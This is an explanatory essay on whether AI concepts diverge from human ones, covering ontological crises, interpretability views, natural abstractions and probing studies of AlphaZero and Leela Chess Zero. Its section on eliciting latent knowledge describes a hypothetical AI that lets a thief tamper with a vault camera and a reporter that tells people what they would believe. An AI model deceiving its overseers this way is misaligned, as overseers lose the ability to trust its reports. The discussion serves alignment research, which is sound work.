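# Superhuman game and science AIs as early evidence on whether AI concepts diverge from human ones

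## What it means for an AI's concepts to differ from ours

Ontology divergence is a difference between the concepts people use to represent the world and those a machine uses. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people state their intentions in human concepts and a machine has to act on them with whatever concepts it has. Nobody knows how much human and machine concepts will differ once machines surpass the best humans at most intellectual work. Programs that already beat every human at one narrow task, such as chess or Go, offer early evidence because researchers can examine their internal computations and compare them with what human experts know.

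### Ontologies and the diamond problem

An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world. A chess player's ontology includes pins, passed pawns and exposed kings. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the word for an artificial agent's model of its environment, and pointed out that a goal that refers to things in that model may have no definite meaning after the agent replaces the model with a better one.

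The standard illustration is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, measured by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. The agent's model treats each atom as a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, so they write a goal that counts type-6 objects attached to four other type-6 objects. Later the agent switches to a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons because it predicts observations better. The new model has no type-6 objects, so a literal count of diamonds comes to zero everywhere. A chemist would say that carbon is whatever has six protons in the nucleus, but nothing in the agent's code makes that connection. Even with the chemist's definition, someone would have to decide whether to count carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary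 carbon, because the original goal doesn't specify.

De Blanc worked through a small example in which an agent models a corridor as four locations and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's method searches for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states that lets each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible. If U is the old goal, the new goal is U∘φ, which translates a new state into old terms and then looks up its old value. The best map he found sends each end of the corridor to the matching end and splits the new middle location almost evenly between the two old inner ones, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. By his own account the method is ad hoc, and the computation becomes intractable for large models.

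In both examples, the programmers wrote the first model, so they knew which parts of it represented carbon atoms or the ends of a corridor. Current systems learn their models from data, and those models are very large collections of unlabelled numbers. Ontology identification is the problem of finding whether such a model represents a given human concept and, if so, where.

### Two circles and four kinds of difference

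Been Kim, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, draws human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, H and M. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, credit the drawing to her and name its three parts: M∩H, the concepts both share; H−M, those only humans have; and M−H, those only the machine has. Researchers disagree about how much lies outside the overlap. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that capable learners in the same world converge on largely the same concepts, predicts that fairly little does.

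Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, introduced the circles using two people instead of a person and a machine. Korean has a word, *jeong*, for an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. To convey it to someone from another culture, she would first have to explain a good deal about Korea. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, since people everywhere at least have families and want to survive.

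A missing concept is one that humans use and the system does not represent, so it falls in H−M. Imagine that a passenger asks a navigation program, which stores roads, distances and speed limits, for a route that will not frighten a nervous driver. The program has no representation of what makes a route frightening, so the request either has no effect or produces a crude substitute, such as a route without motorways. Missing concepts are a problem for anyone who wants to give such an instruction, but they are comparatively easy to discover because they cause failures on everyday requests.

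With a machine-only concept, in M−H, the difficulty is that people lack the concept. Suppose a bank's fraud filter responds to a pattern in the timing of purchases that no investigator has noticed or named. The bank cannot write a rule forbidding or requiring the pattern's use, and a reviewer reading the filter's decisions cannot tell a sound use from an unsound one. Kim thinks the machine behaviour people are least prepared for is likely to come from this region, and she also hopes to find things worth learning there.

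The diagram is less useful for near-match concepts, which agree with human concepts on ordinary cases but differ on rare ones. A child who thinks "fish" means "animal with fins that lives in water" will identify fish correctly at any pond but will mistake dolphins for fish. Anyone who tests the child only at ponds will place the concept in the overlap. This is probably the most dangerous kind of difference for someone relying on a learned value, because the system passes the tests people think to set but fails in circumstances they did not foresee.

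Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect near-matches to be the norm. They think that even where humans and AIs seem to share a concept, careful inspection would show that the two versions differ. Their example is a single unit in a language model that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its output tracked the positive or negative tone of text reasonably well. They would rather give it a new name, to remind researchers that it only partly resembles human sentiment. However, this is a position paper that takes the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise, so experiments are needed to establish how often near-matches occur.

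Finally, an AI and a human can share the same concepts but make different decisions because they weight those concepts differently. Two people looking for a flat may both understand rent, daylight and the walk to the station, yet one chooses a bright flat an hour from the centre and the other chooses a dark one in the centre. Kim's diagram doesn't show this difference, because every concept involved is in the overlap. A machine that has learned both honesty and kindness may understand an instruction perfectly but balance the two in a way its users would reject. Users can at least see the disagreement whenever the two considerations conflict, and can argue about it in words they already have.

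### How an AlphaZero-style system works

Much of the detailed evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program DeepMind built to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, which has two parts, a neural network and a search.

The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, (**p**, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The policy output **p** gives every possible move a probability. The value output v estimates the result of the game as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

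Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has seldom tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average value of each move that led there. Each pass through a move counts as a visit, and in a match the program plays the move with the most visits. The total number of visits measures how many positions the program examines before it moves. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move.

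Training is by self-play: the system plays against itself and sees no human games. It starts with random parameters and therefore with random moves. For every position in a finished game, the program keeps the distribution of visits over moves, **π**, and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

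The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's initial move preferences towards the moves the search chose after looking ahead, and the last keeps the parameters small. Because the search usually picks slightly better moves than the network alone, training on those moves improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

Silver and his co-workers gave the program the rules, an input format that matches the grid of the board, and little else. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. This skill is narrow, though. The team trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

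Researchers had found human-like concepts in neural networks before, but those networks had learned from human text or from pictures that people had labelled. An old objection was that the concepts might have come from the data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argued that self-play avoids this objection, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and had no human data to copy from.

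### Reading a concept off a network

A network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, and each produces 16,384 unlabeled activations for a given position.

To look for a human concept in a network's activations, researchers first turn the concept into something they can calculate. McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or a graded score for king safety. They then train a linear probe, a simple model that estimates this number by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight, summing the results and adding a constant. The probe computes **w**·**z** + b, where **z** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and b the constant.

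A toy network with only three activations is enough to show the method. A chess expert rates how exposed the king is in five positions:

| Position | Activations | Expert's rating | Probe: 2 × first − third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 5, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (3, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| D | (1, 4, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| E (kept back) | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Fitting the probe to A, B, C and D gives the weights (2, 0, −1) and a constant of zero. The perfect match on those four rows is not informative, because three weights and a constant can nearly always fit four examples. Position E is the test because it was not used in the fit, and the probe gets it right. With thousands of activations, a probe can far more easily fit its examples without finding the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained on up to 100,000 positions, penalised the probe for using many activations, and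 scored it on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For graded concepts the score is r², which is 1 when the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average.

The weights (2, 0, −1) also define a direction in the three-dimensional space of activations. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector. Multiplying each of a position's activations by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present, which is 5 for position C and 0 for D. A concept vector need not come from human ratings. Schut and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a "unit of knowledge" that helps with a task, which allows for concepts no human has described.

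A probe can score well even when the network's concept only nearly matches the human one. Suppose the toy network's first activation really registers an enemy queen near the king. Because queens do much of the attacking in chess, the probe would score well on ordinary positions. But in a position where two rooks and a knight attack the king with no queen on the board, the activations are (0, 3, 0) and the probe outputs 0, while the expert gives the position a 5. McGrath and colleagues concede the general point that a probe cannot tell the human concept from something else that usually goes along with it.

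Low scores are also ambiguous, because the network may lack the concept or may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Schut and colleagues describe the assumption that concepts lie along straight directions as strong, though with a good record. Where the human score mixes facts with judgement, as a rating of "threats" does, the network may represent every threat but weight them differently.

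### Why winning does not settle the matter

A program can beat every human without knowing anything that no human knows. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have. For their purposes, they group the last two as superhuman knowledge. But these are separate findings when the question is whether AI concepts diverge from ours. A program that makes better use of shared concepts shows at most that it weights them differently, while new knowledge would mean that it has concepts people lack.

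Computing power alone can make an AI superhuman, without any concepts that are alien to us. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat was far stronger than any human, and it judged positions by features that people had written into it, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It applied them to about 70 million positions a second.

AlphaZero is a harder case because it examined only about 80 thousand positions a second, so more of its strength must come from how well its network evaluates each one. The network could be weighing familiar concepts precisely or using unfamiliar ones. It also calculated far more than any grandmaster can.

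The same doubt applies to AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished expert commentators, and Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of knowledge unique to a machine. Hewitt and colleagues say more cautiously that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, "may have had a general concept" behind the move. If it did, nobody has yet worked out what the concept was.

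## 2016–2021: What was expected before anyone looked inside

### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Early in the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to Lee's stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They often play it against a stone on the third line, but teachers advised against playing it against a stone on the fourth line, because the defender can push along the edge and take a large strip of territory in exchange for the attacker's gains in the centre. A commentator on the English-language broadcast at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply and lost the game.

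Unlike AlphaZero, this version of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. David Silver, who led the project at DeepMind, later checked the program's records and found that it had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. The program still chose the move after looking ahead.

That figure measures how rarely people play the move, and it is a poor guide to the concept behind it. Suppose a player scores each candidate move by adding its territory to half its influence, meaning the help it gives to fights elsewhere. An ordinary move with 10 points of territory and 6 of influence scores 13. The shoulder hit, with 7 and 10, scores 12, so the player rejects it. A program that counts influence at 0.8 scores the ordinary move 14.8 and the shoulder hit 15, so it plays the shoulder hit. A second program keeps the human weights but reads far enough ahead to see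 the new stone earning two more points of territory, which raises the shoulder hit to 14. A third uses a concept that no human has. All three play the shoulder hit, so a spectator cannot tell from the move which program is playing.

Telling them apart requires examining the program's internal computations, and hardly anyone did that for several years after the match. People based their expectations on other neural networks or on general arguments about where concepts come from.

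### Olah's curve

Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, up to a point. The best-known account of this view is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented that he found it "pretty accurate".

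The account includes a graph of how easily people can interpret models of increasing strength. The line starts high, with simple models such as linear regression. A regression that predicts house prices from floor area has one coefficient, the price of an extra square metre, which anyone can read.

The line drops for larger models, which are messier. Olah's theory is that these models rely on confused, near-match concepts because they lack the capacity to express the ones they need. A small image classifier with no room for the concept of a dog might use "fur near grass" instead.

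The line then climbs again as models become able to represent the human concepts they lacked during the dip. As an example, Hubinger notes that Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Olah expected the climb to continue until roughly human-level performance, and then expected the line to fall again as models moved on to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. Models would become harder to interpret at that stage because people don't have those concepts.

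The comparison of image classifiers supports only the climb in Olah's graph. He offered the final drop as a hypothesis, without examples. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post about a year later and doubted even the climb. He wrote that the classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but that nobody knew in detail how the networks built them. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activated a given unit, they often got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also pointed out that a system's concepts can be simple but hard to find. People easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists can't identify most of them from the wiring of a brain. A low point on Olah's graph could therefore mean that a model's concepts are strange, or that researchers' tools are poor.

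Filan suggested Go as a test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from watching them play, such as which corner sequences favour which side. But he knew of nothing new about Go that anyone had learned by examining a program's internals, despite some attempts to visualise them. Mathematicians have an exact theory of the last stage of a Go game, and as far as Filan knew, nobody had found out whether the programs had learned it.

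Another reader asked Olah where he would place AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go entirely from self-play. Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without studying the program. He thought it must have abstractions that human players don't have or anticipate, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He added that the same is true of ordinary vision models, from which he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. So Olah expected machine-only concepts at every level of ability, including below human level, and expected them to become harder to learn as systems became stronger.

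The exchange also exposed an ambiguity in the graph. AlphaGo Zero was far above human level at Go but could do nothing else. It belongs well down the final slope if "human-level performance" means performance at the task in hand, but near the start of the axis if it means general ability.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had a more general reason to expect machines to share our concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he describes an abstraction as a short summary of a complicated system that keeps whatever matters for predicting things far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. If X is the complete state of the gear, f(X) its angle and Y the state of a distant part of the machine, then

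P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Once you know the angle, knowing about the atoms doesn't improve your prediction.

Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason such summaries exist. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, the slightest uncertainty about their starting positions grows until nobody can predict where any one ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas.

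According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries. If all three claims are true, alignment becomes much simpler, because people care about things like trees and other people, and a capable AI would already have concepts for them.

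Wentworth presented this as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form. The field has remained small; a later survey of alignment research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on natural abstractions.

Wentworth's claims are about the physical world, and it isn't obvious how well they apply to a board game. In chess, the closest equivalent of "far away" is many moves later. Some summaries stay useful that long, since being a rook ahead usually still matters 30 moves later, however the player won the rook. But chess has no random noise to erase the details. Moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw, so a good player may need concepts that track many small details.

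Chess concepts are also tied to a game that people invented. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk website, argues that even a very advanced AI would probably pick out dogs and chairs by much the same features as we do, since there may be no better way. It considers alien concepts much more likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with more useful ones. It gives chess as an example of a third type, concepts made for a particular purpose, and finds less reason for different minds to converge on those. If that is right, an unfamiliar concept in a chess program is fairly weak evidence about how an AI would represent dogs or people.

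### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, expects far less overlap. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth concluded that most of their disagreement about AI stemmed from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he believed Yudkowsky rejects.

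Wentworth then considered what would follow from rejecting it. If people built agents much more capable than themselves, and human concepts had no faithful translation into the agents' own, instructions would lose their intended meaning because the agents could not represent what the words mean. An agent built to keep humans alive would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something that used fewer resources. Wentworth agreed with Yudkowsky that disaster would then be nearly certain. He put the probability that Yudkowsky was basically right about human concepts failing to translate at perhaps 10–20%.

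Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was less absolute than the line from his list. He expected noticeable agreement on concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more disagreement on concepts about actions and the uses of things, and the most on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort might lack this category, or might have several categories that divide the same cases differently. He thought human values were heavily reflective, so the overlap would be smallest on the concepts that matter most for alignment.

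Yudkowsky also suspected that he and Wentworth mainly disagreed about whether current training methods can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal. Wentworth answered that he did not expect current methods to do this either. They were therefore closer on training than Yudkowsky had supposed, which makes the question about concepts more important to their disagreement.

Chess has concepts of all three kinds, though Yudkowsky was not writing about games. Whether a pawn is passed is a fact about the board. A threat depends on what a player can do next. A grandmaster's judgement that a position is "hard to defend" depends partly on human limits, such as fatigue and time pressure, which AlphaZero doesn't share. His view implies that a program's concepts should match ours best for passed pawns and worst for positions that are hard to defend.

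### The mismatch in "Eliciting latent knowledge"

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, looked for a way to get honest answers from an AI that would work even if its concepts diverged severely from human ones. They did not forecast how far the concepts would diverge.

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery by considering many sequences of actions, predicting what the security camera would show after each, and carrying out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict the false picture, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere. The owners would like to ask the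 AI directly whether the diamond is still in the vault.

They could train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer such questions. The training examples would have to be simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the AI and the human each model the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location from the AI's variables and reports the human description that fits it. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

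In the simple cases the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either one. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a trick that people would miss. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

A natural remedy is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, then train the reporter on the operator's answers. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could pass this test too by simulating a more careful human. If a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, the simulated human checks them all and catches the operator's trick. The reporter still uses only human concepts, so it would miss a trick that depends on something outside them. This is why a follow-up post, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists arbitrarily severe "ontology mismatches"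 among the conditions that make the problem especially hard. With a severe enough mismatch, even an AI assistant could not explain the trick in terms people could follow.

The proposal assumes that a correct translation exists. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translation should do, or even why we should expect one to exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so it should be possible to translate from one to reality and from there to the other.

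They also accept that the worst cases may never arise. They study these cases because they fear that a method could work on human-level AI but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. For example, a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail quickly once those systems become superhuman "in key domains". They also worry that clear warnings might come only when the danger is very close.

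### The argument for postponement

If Olah's curve is roughly right, there is a case for leaving ontology identification until later. None of these authors sets out the whole case, but its parts are as follows:

1. An AI's concepts stay close enough to ours for people to find and check them until the AI is well beyond human level.
2. Before it reaches that point, an AI can do useful alignment research, including research on ontology identification.
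3. People can judge whether that research is sound, since they can still understand the AI that produced it.
4. There is enough time to finish the work and put it to use before anyone builds an AI with alien concepts.
5. The solution continues to work as AI concepts become more alien, or each generation of AI can find a solution for the next.

It follows that researchers today can concentrate on other problems and let future AI systems help with this one.

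Much of the support for the last premise comes from Hubinger. He thinks Olah's curve drops at the end because it assumes an unaided human is doing the interpreting. For an "amplified overseer", a person working with AI assistance, interpretability might keep rising or at least level off. He also notes that interpretability could be useful up to and including human-level general AI, though perhaps not far beyond it. That is more reassuring if AI improves gradually than if it improves in a sudden jump.

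Christiano and colleagues give reasons to doubt that there will be enough time and that a solution that works at one level will work at the next. Their vault example also casts doubt on people's ability to judge an AI's research. If training can reward a reporter for telling people what they would have believed anyway, it can reward an AI researcher for producing arguments that merely look convincing. Understanding the AI better would help, but that understanding partly depends on ontology identification.

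Researchers can use game programs to test the first premise, that an AI's concepts stay close to ours until it is well beyond human level. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but it cannot read or do alignment research. If its chess concepts already differ from ours in important ways, then divergence began before we had an AI that could help us deal with it.

A defender of postponement can reply that the comparison should be made field by field. AlphaZero is far beyond human level at chess, so on Olah's curve it ought to have strange chess concepts, but that need not apply to an AI that is only as good as people at everything. However, AI abilities are uneven, so by the time a system can do useful alignment research, it will probably be superhuman in some other fields and may have alien concepts there. The defender then has to show that the concepts people need for checking its work,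 such as honesty and harm, are not among the alien ones. Evidence from outside games can also address whether divergence follows skill in one field or general ability.

The kind of divergence also matters. If a superhuman program shared human concepts but weighted them differently, that would weaken the argument only slightly. Concepts that almost but don't quite match human ones would weaken it much more, because Olah's curve associates them with weak models.

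The table below applies each view to a superhuman chess or Go program. Olah commented on such a program directly, but the other predictions are inferences from more general statements.

| View | What to expect inside the program | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Olah, as described by Hubinger | Crisp concepts, including some no player has, which people can learn with effort | Confused concepts despite superhuman strength |
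| Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis | Most of the main human concepts, in approximately the same form | A basic human concept that the program lacks or only nearly matches |
| Yudkowsky, in his reply to Wentworth | Good overlap on facts about the board, less on threats and plans, least on judgements that depend on the player's own limits | Equally close overlap on all three |
| Christiano and colleagues | No forecast, but a severe mismatch is possible | No result from a game, since they claim only that a mismatch could arise |
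| The argument for postponement | Little divergence, because the program is nowhere near able to help with alignment research | Important differences in a program that can do nothing except play |

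## 2021–2022: Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

The first detailed study of AlphaZero's internals found many human chess concepts in the network. McGrath and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, trained linear probes for 209 concepts on every layer of the chess network and at many points in its training. They released the study in 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022. Co-author Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, assessed the program's games qualitatively.

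### The concepts and the probes

The researchers took 93 of the concepts from the chess engine Stockfish 8, which gives separate scores for material, king safety, threats and other features. They used these scores, and the total, as stand-ins for what players mean by the same words. They programmed the other 116 concepts themselves, most of them narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork) or how many passed pawns a player has. Every concept had to be computable, so the study left out anything players know that nobody has written as a formula.

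The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games, so the probes saw only positions that people had reached.

For a graded concept, the researchers chose the probe's weights **w** and constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (**w**·**z**ₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖**w**‖₁ + |b|),

where **z**ₙ and cₙ are the activations and the concept's value for position n, and N is the number of positions. The second part is the penalty for using many activations. It adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, which pushes most of them to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the weighted sum into a probability. Half the positions contain the concept, so a probe that answers correctly a fraction a of the time scores 2a − 1, and guessing scores 0.

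A concept can score high just because it is easy to read from the board, so the researchers ran the same regression on the network's raw input and on an untrained network with random weights. They also ran it with random labels, which scored zero everywhere. Any gain over the input and the untrained network must come from something AlphaZero learned.

### What, when and where

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues plotted the score against the layer and the training step, and called the result a what-when-where plot. In many of these plots, scores stay low throughout the network until about step 32,000 of one million, then rise quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climb through the early layers and level off around layer 10 of 20. A second training run, started from different random weights, produced matching plots.

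The study reports most scores as colours on these plots. The total Stockfish score is an exception, with a figure in the text.

| Concept | How well a probe predicts it in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Can the player capture the enemy queen? | High |
| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move, if it were their turn? | High, and rising all the way through the network |
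| Stockfish 8's threat score | Fairly low, with an early peak and a steep fall |
| Stockfish 8's imbalance score (which rewards, for example, two bishops against a bishop and a knight) | Early peak, then a steep fall |
| Number of the player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop | Low even at its peak |
| Number of pieces on one side | High everywhere, but equally high from the raw input |

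Yudkowsky's view implies that AlphaZero's concepts overlap well with human ones on facts about the board and less on threats. The threat score is lower than the total score, but the concepts with low scores are disproportionately about pawns, and many of those are plain facts about the board. The pawn scores may be low because a player usually has more pawns than any other piece, spread over many squares, and a probe restricted to few activations may miss some of them. The same restriction may lower the general threat score, since probes predict specific threats, to the queen and the king, very well. AlphaZero may also weight threats differently from Stockfish, but a low score doesn't establish that.

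### Where the scores fall

A few human concepts become harder to predict from AlphaZero's network late in training, as would be expected if it moved beyond them as it became stronger. The threat score first becomes easier to predict and then harder. Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. The chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already argued from AlphaZero's games that it evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8, and McGrath and colleagues took the decline in predictability as evidence of this difference inside the network.

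AlphaZero's departure from Stockfish 8's material score is the best sign of divergence in the study, but a modest one. Stockfish 8 is a weaker player than AlphaZero, and its material score includes adjustments that its programmers chose, so AlphaZero could depart from that score without departing from what a grandmaster means by material. The simplest version of the concept, the difference in piece values between the two sides, becomes easier to predict from deeper layers of the network.

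A fall from one layer to the next in the finished network is even weaker evidence. The network may compute a concept early, use it to compute something else and then drop it. Or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of errors made by the layer 10 probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many came from the middle of an exchange, when one queen had been captured and the other was about to be. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search always continues to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the recapture. This is a small example of a near-match concept, though the cause is harmless, since the two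 programs divide the work between evaluation and search differently.

### How much weight each concept gets

A second kind of regression tested for different weighting. McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value output v from human concepts alone, using

v̂ = tanh(**w**·**c** + b),

where **c** lists the concept values and the tanh function keeps the answer between −1 and 1. When **c** contained only the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the fitted weights settled close to the values in beginners' books by 128,000 steps. Those books count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine.

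McGrath and colleagues then tried six of Stockfish's broader scores. They found that material carried a significant weight by 2,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats did so only after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000. Doggers points out in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that material then lost some of its importance while the subtler concepts gained. Human players learn in roughly this order too. But these weights are averages over many positions, so they could hide large disagreements about particular sacrifices.

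### Openings, and Kramnik's reading of the games

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while human first moves became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety in bits, where an even choice among n moves counts as log₂ n. The untrained network spreads its probability evenly over all 20 legal first moves, which gives 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the average was 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone pushed the king's pawn two squares, and the figure is 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to an even choice among three to four moves.

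The comparison is rough because the human record consists mostly of games by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes games from early in its training, when it was still a beginner. Self-play also adds random noise to make the program explore, which keeps some probability on every first move.

The Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move, gives a cleaner comparison. Black has two main replies, a pawn move to a6 and a knight move called the Berlin Defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but Kramnik made it fashionable by using it in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero networks from separate training runs. Two put about 90% of their probability on the Berlin, and the other two put nearly as much on a6. Players now consider the moves about equally good, so each network's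 preference seems more or less accidental. The main concepts emerged in much the same way in both of the runs the researchers probed, so they look more stable than the choice of moves. That fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, although two runs of the same design are a small sample.

Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps by reading their games against one another, before he had seen any of the other results. He thought the earliest version valued pieces crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. The next version valued them well and won all 100 of its games against the first. He saw better judgement of king safety at 64,000 steps, and much better judgement of which attacks would work at 128,000. The probes had also shown material coming first and king safety later, so two quite different methods gave the same order.

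He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before slow positional play. To test this, the researchers had the later versions play from ten tactical and ten positional openings. The 128,000-step version beat the 64,000-step one in 53.7% of the tactical games and 37.8% of the positional ones, mainly because more of the positional games were draws. McGrath and colleagues call this result circumstantial evidence for his view.

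### Whether the network uses the concept

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. In AlphaZero, for example, a probe can read Stockfish's imbalance score from the early layers, but that score has almost no weight in predicting the network's evaluation.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change that concept and see what happens. McGrath and colleagues explained why this is difficult in chess. If a queen is pinned to its king, researchers can't remove the opponent's chance to capture the queen without changing much else on the board. Editing the network's activations instead may put the network in a state it would never reach in play.

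Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, avoided the problem by copying activations from one real run of the network to another. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an openly available engine that works like AlphaZero, and switched off its search so that the network alone chose the move. Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

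In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Choosing the knight move for the right reason requires looking ahead to the rook move. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added or removed. They then copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original. If replacing the activations for h4 makes the network less likely to choose the knight move, its choice must have relied on information stored there.

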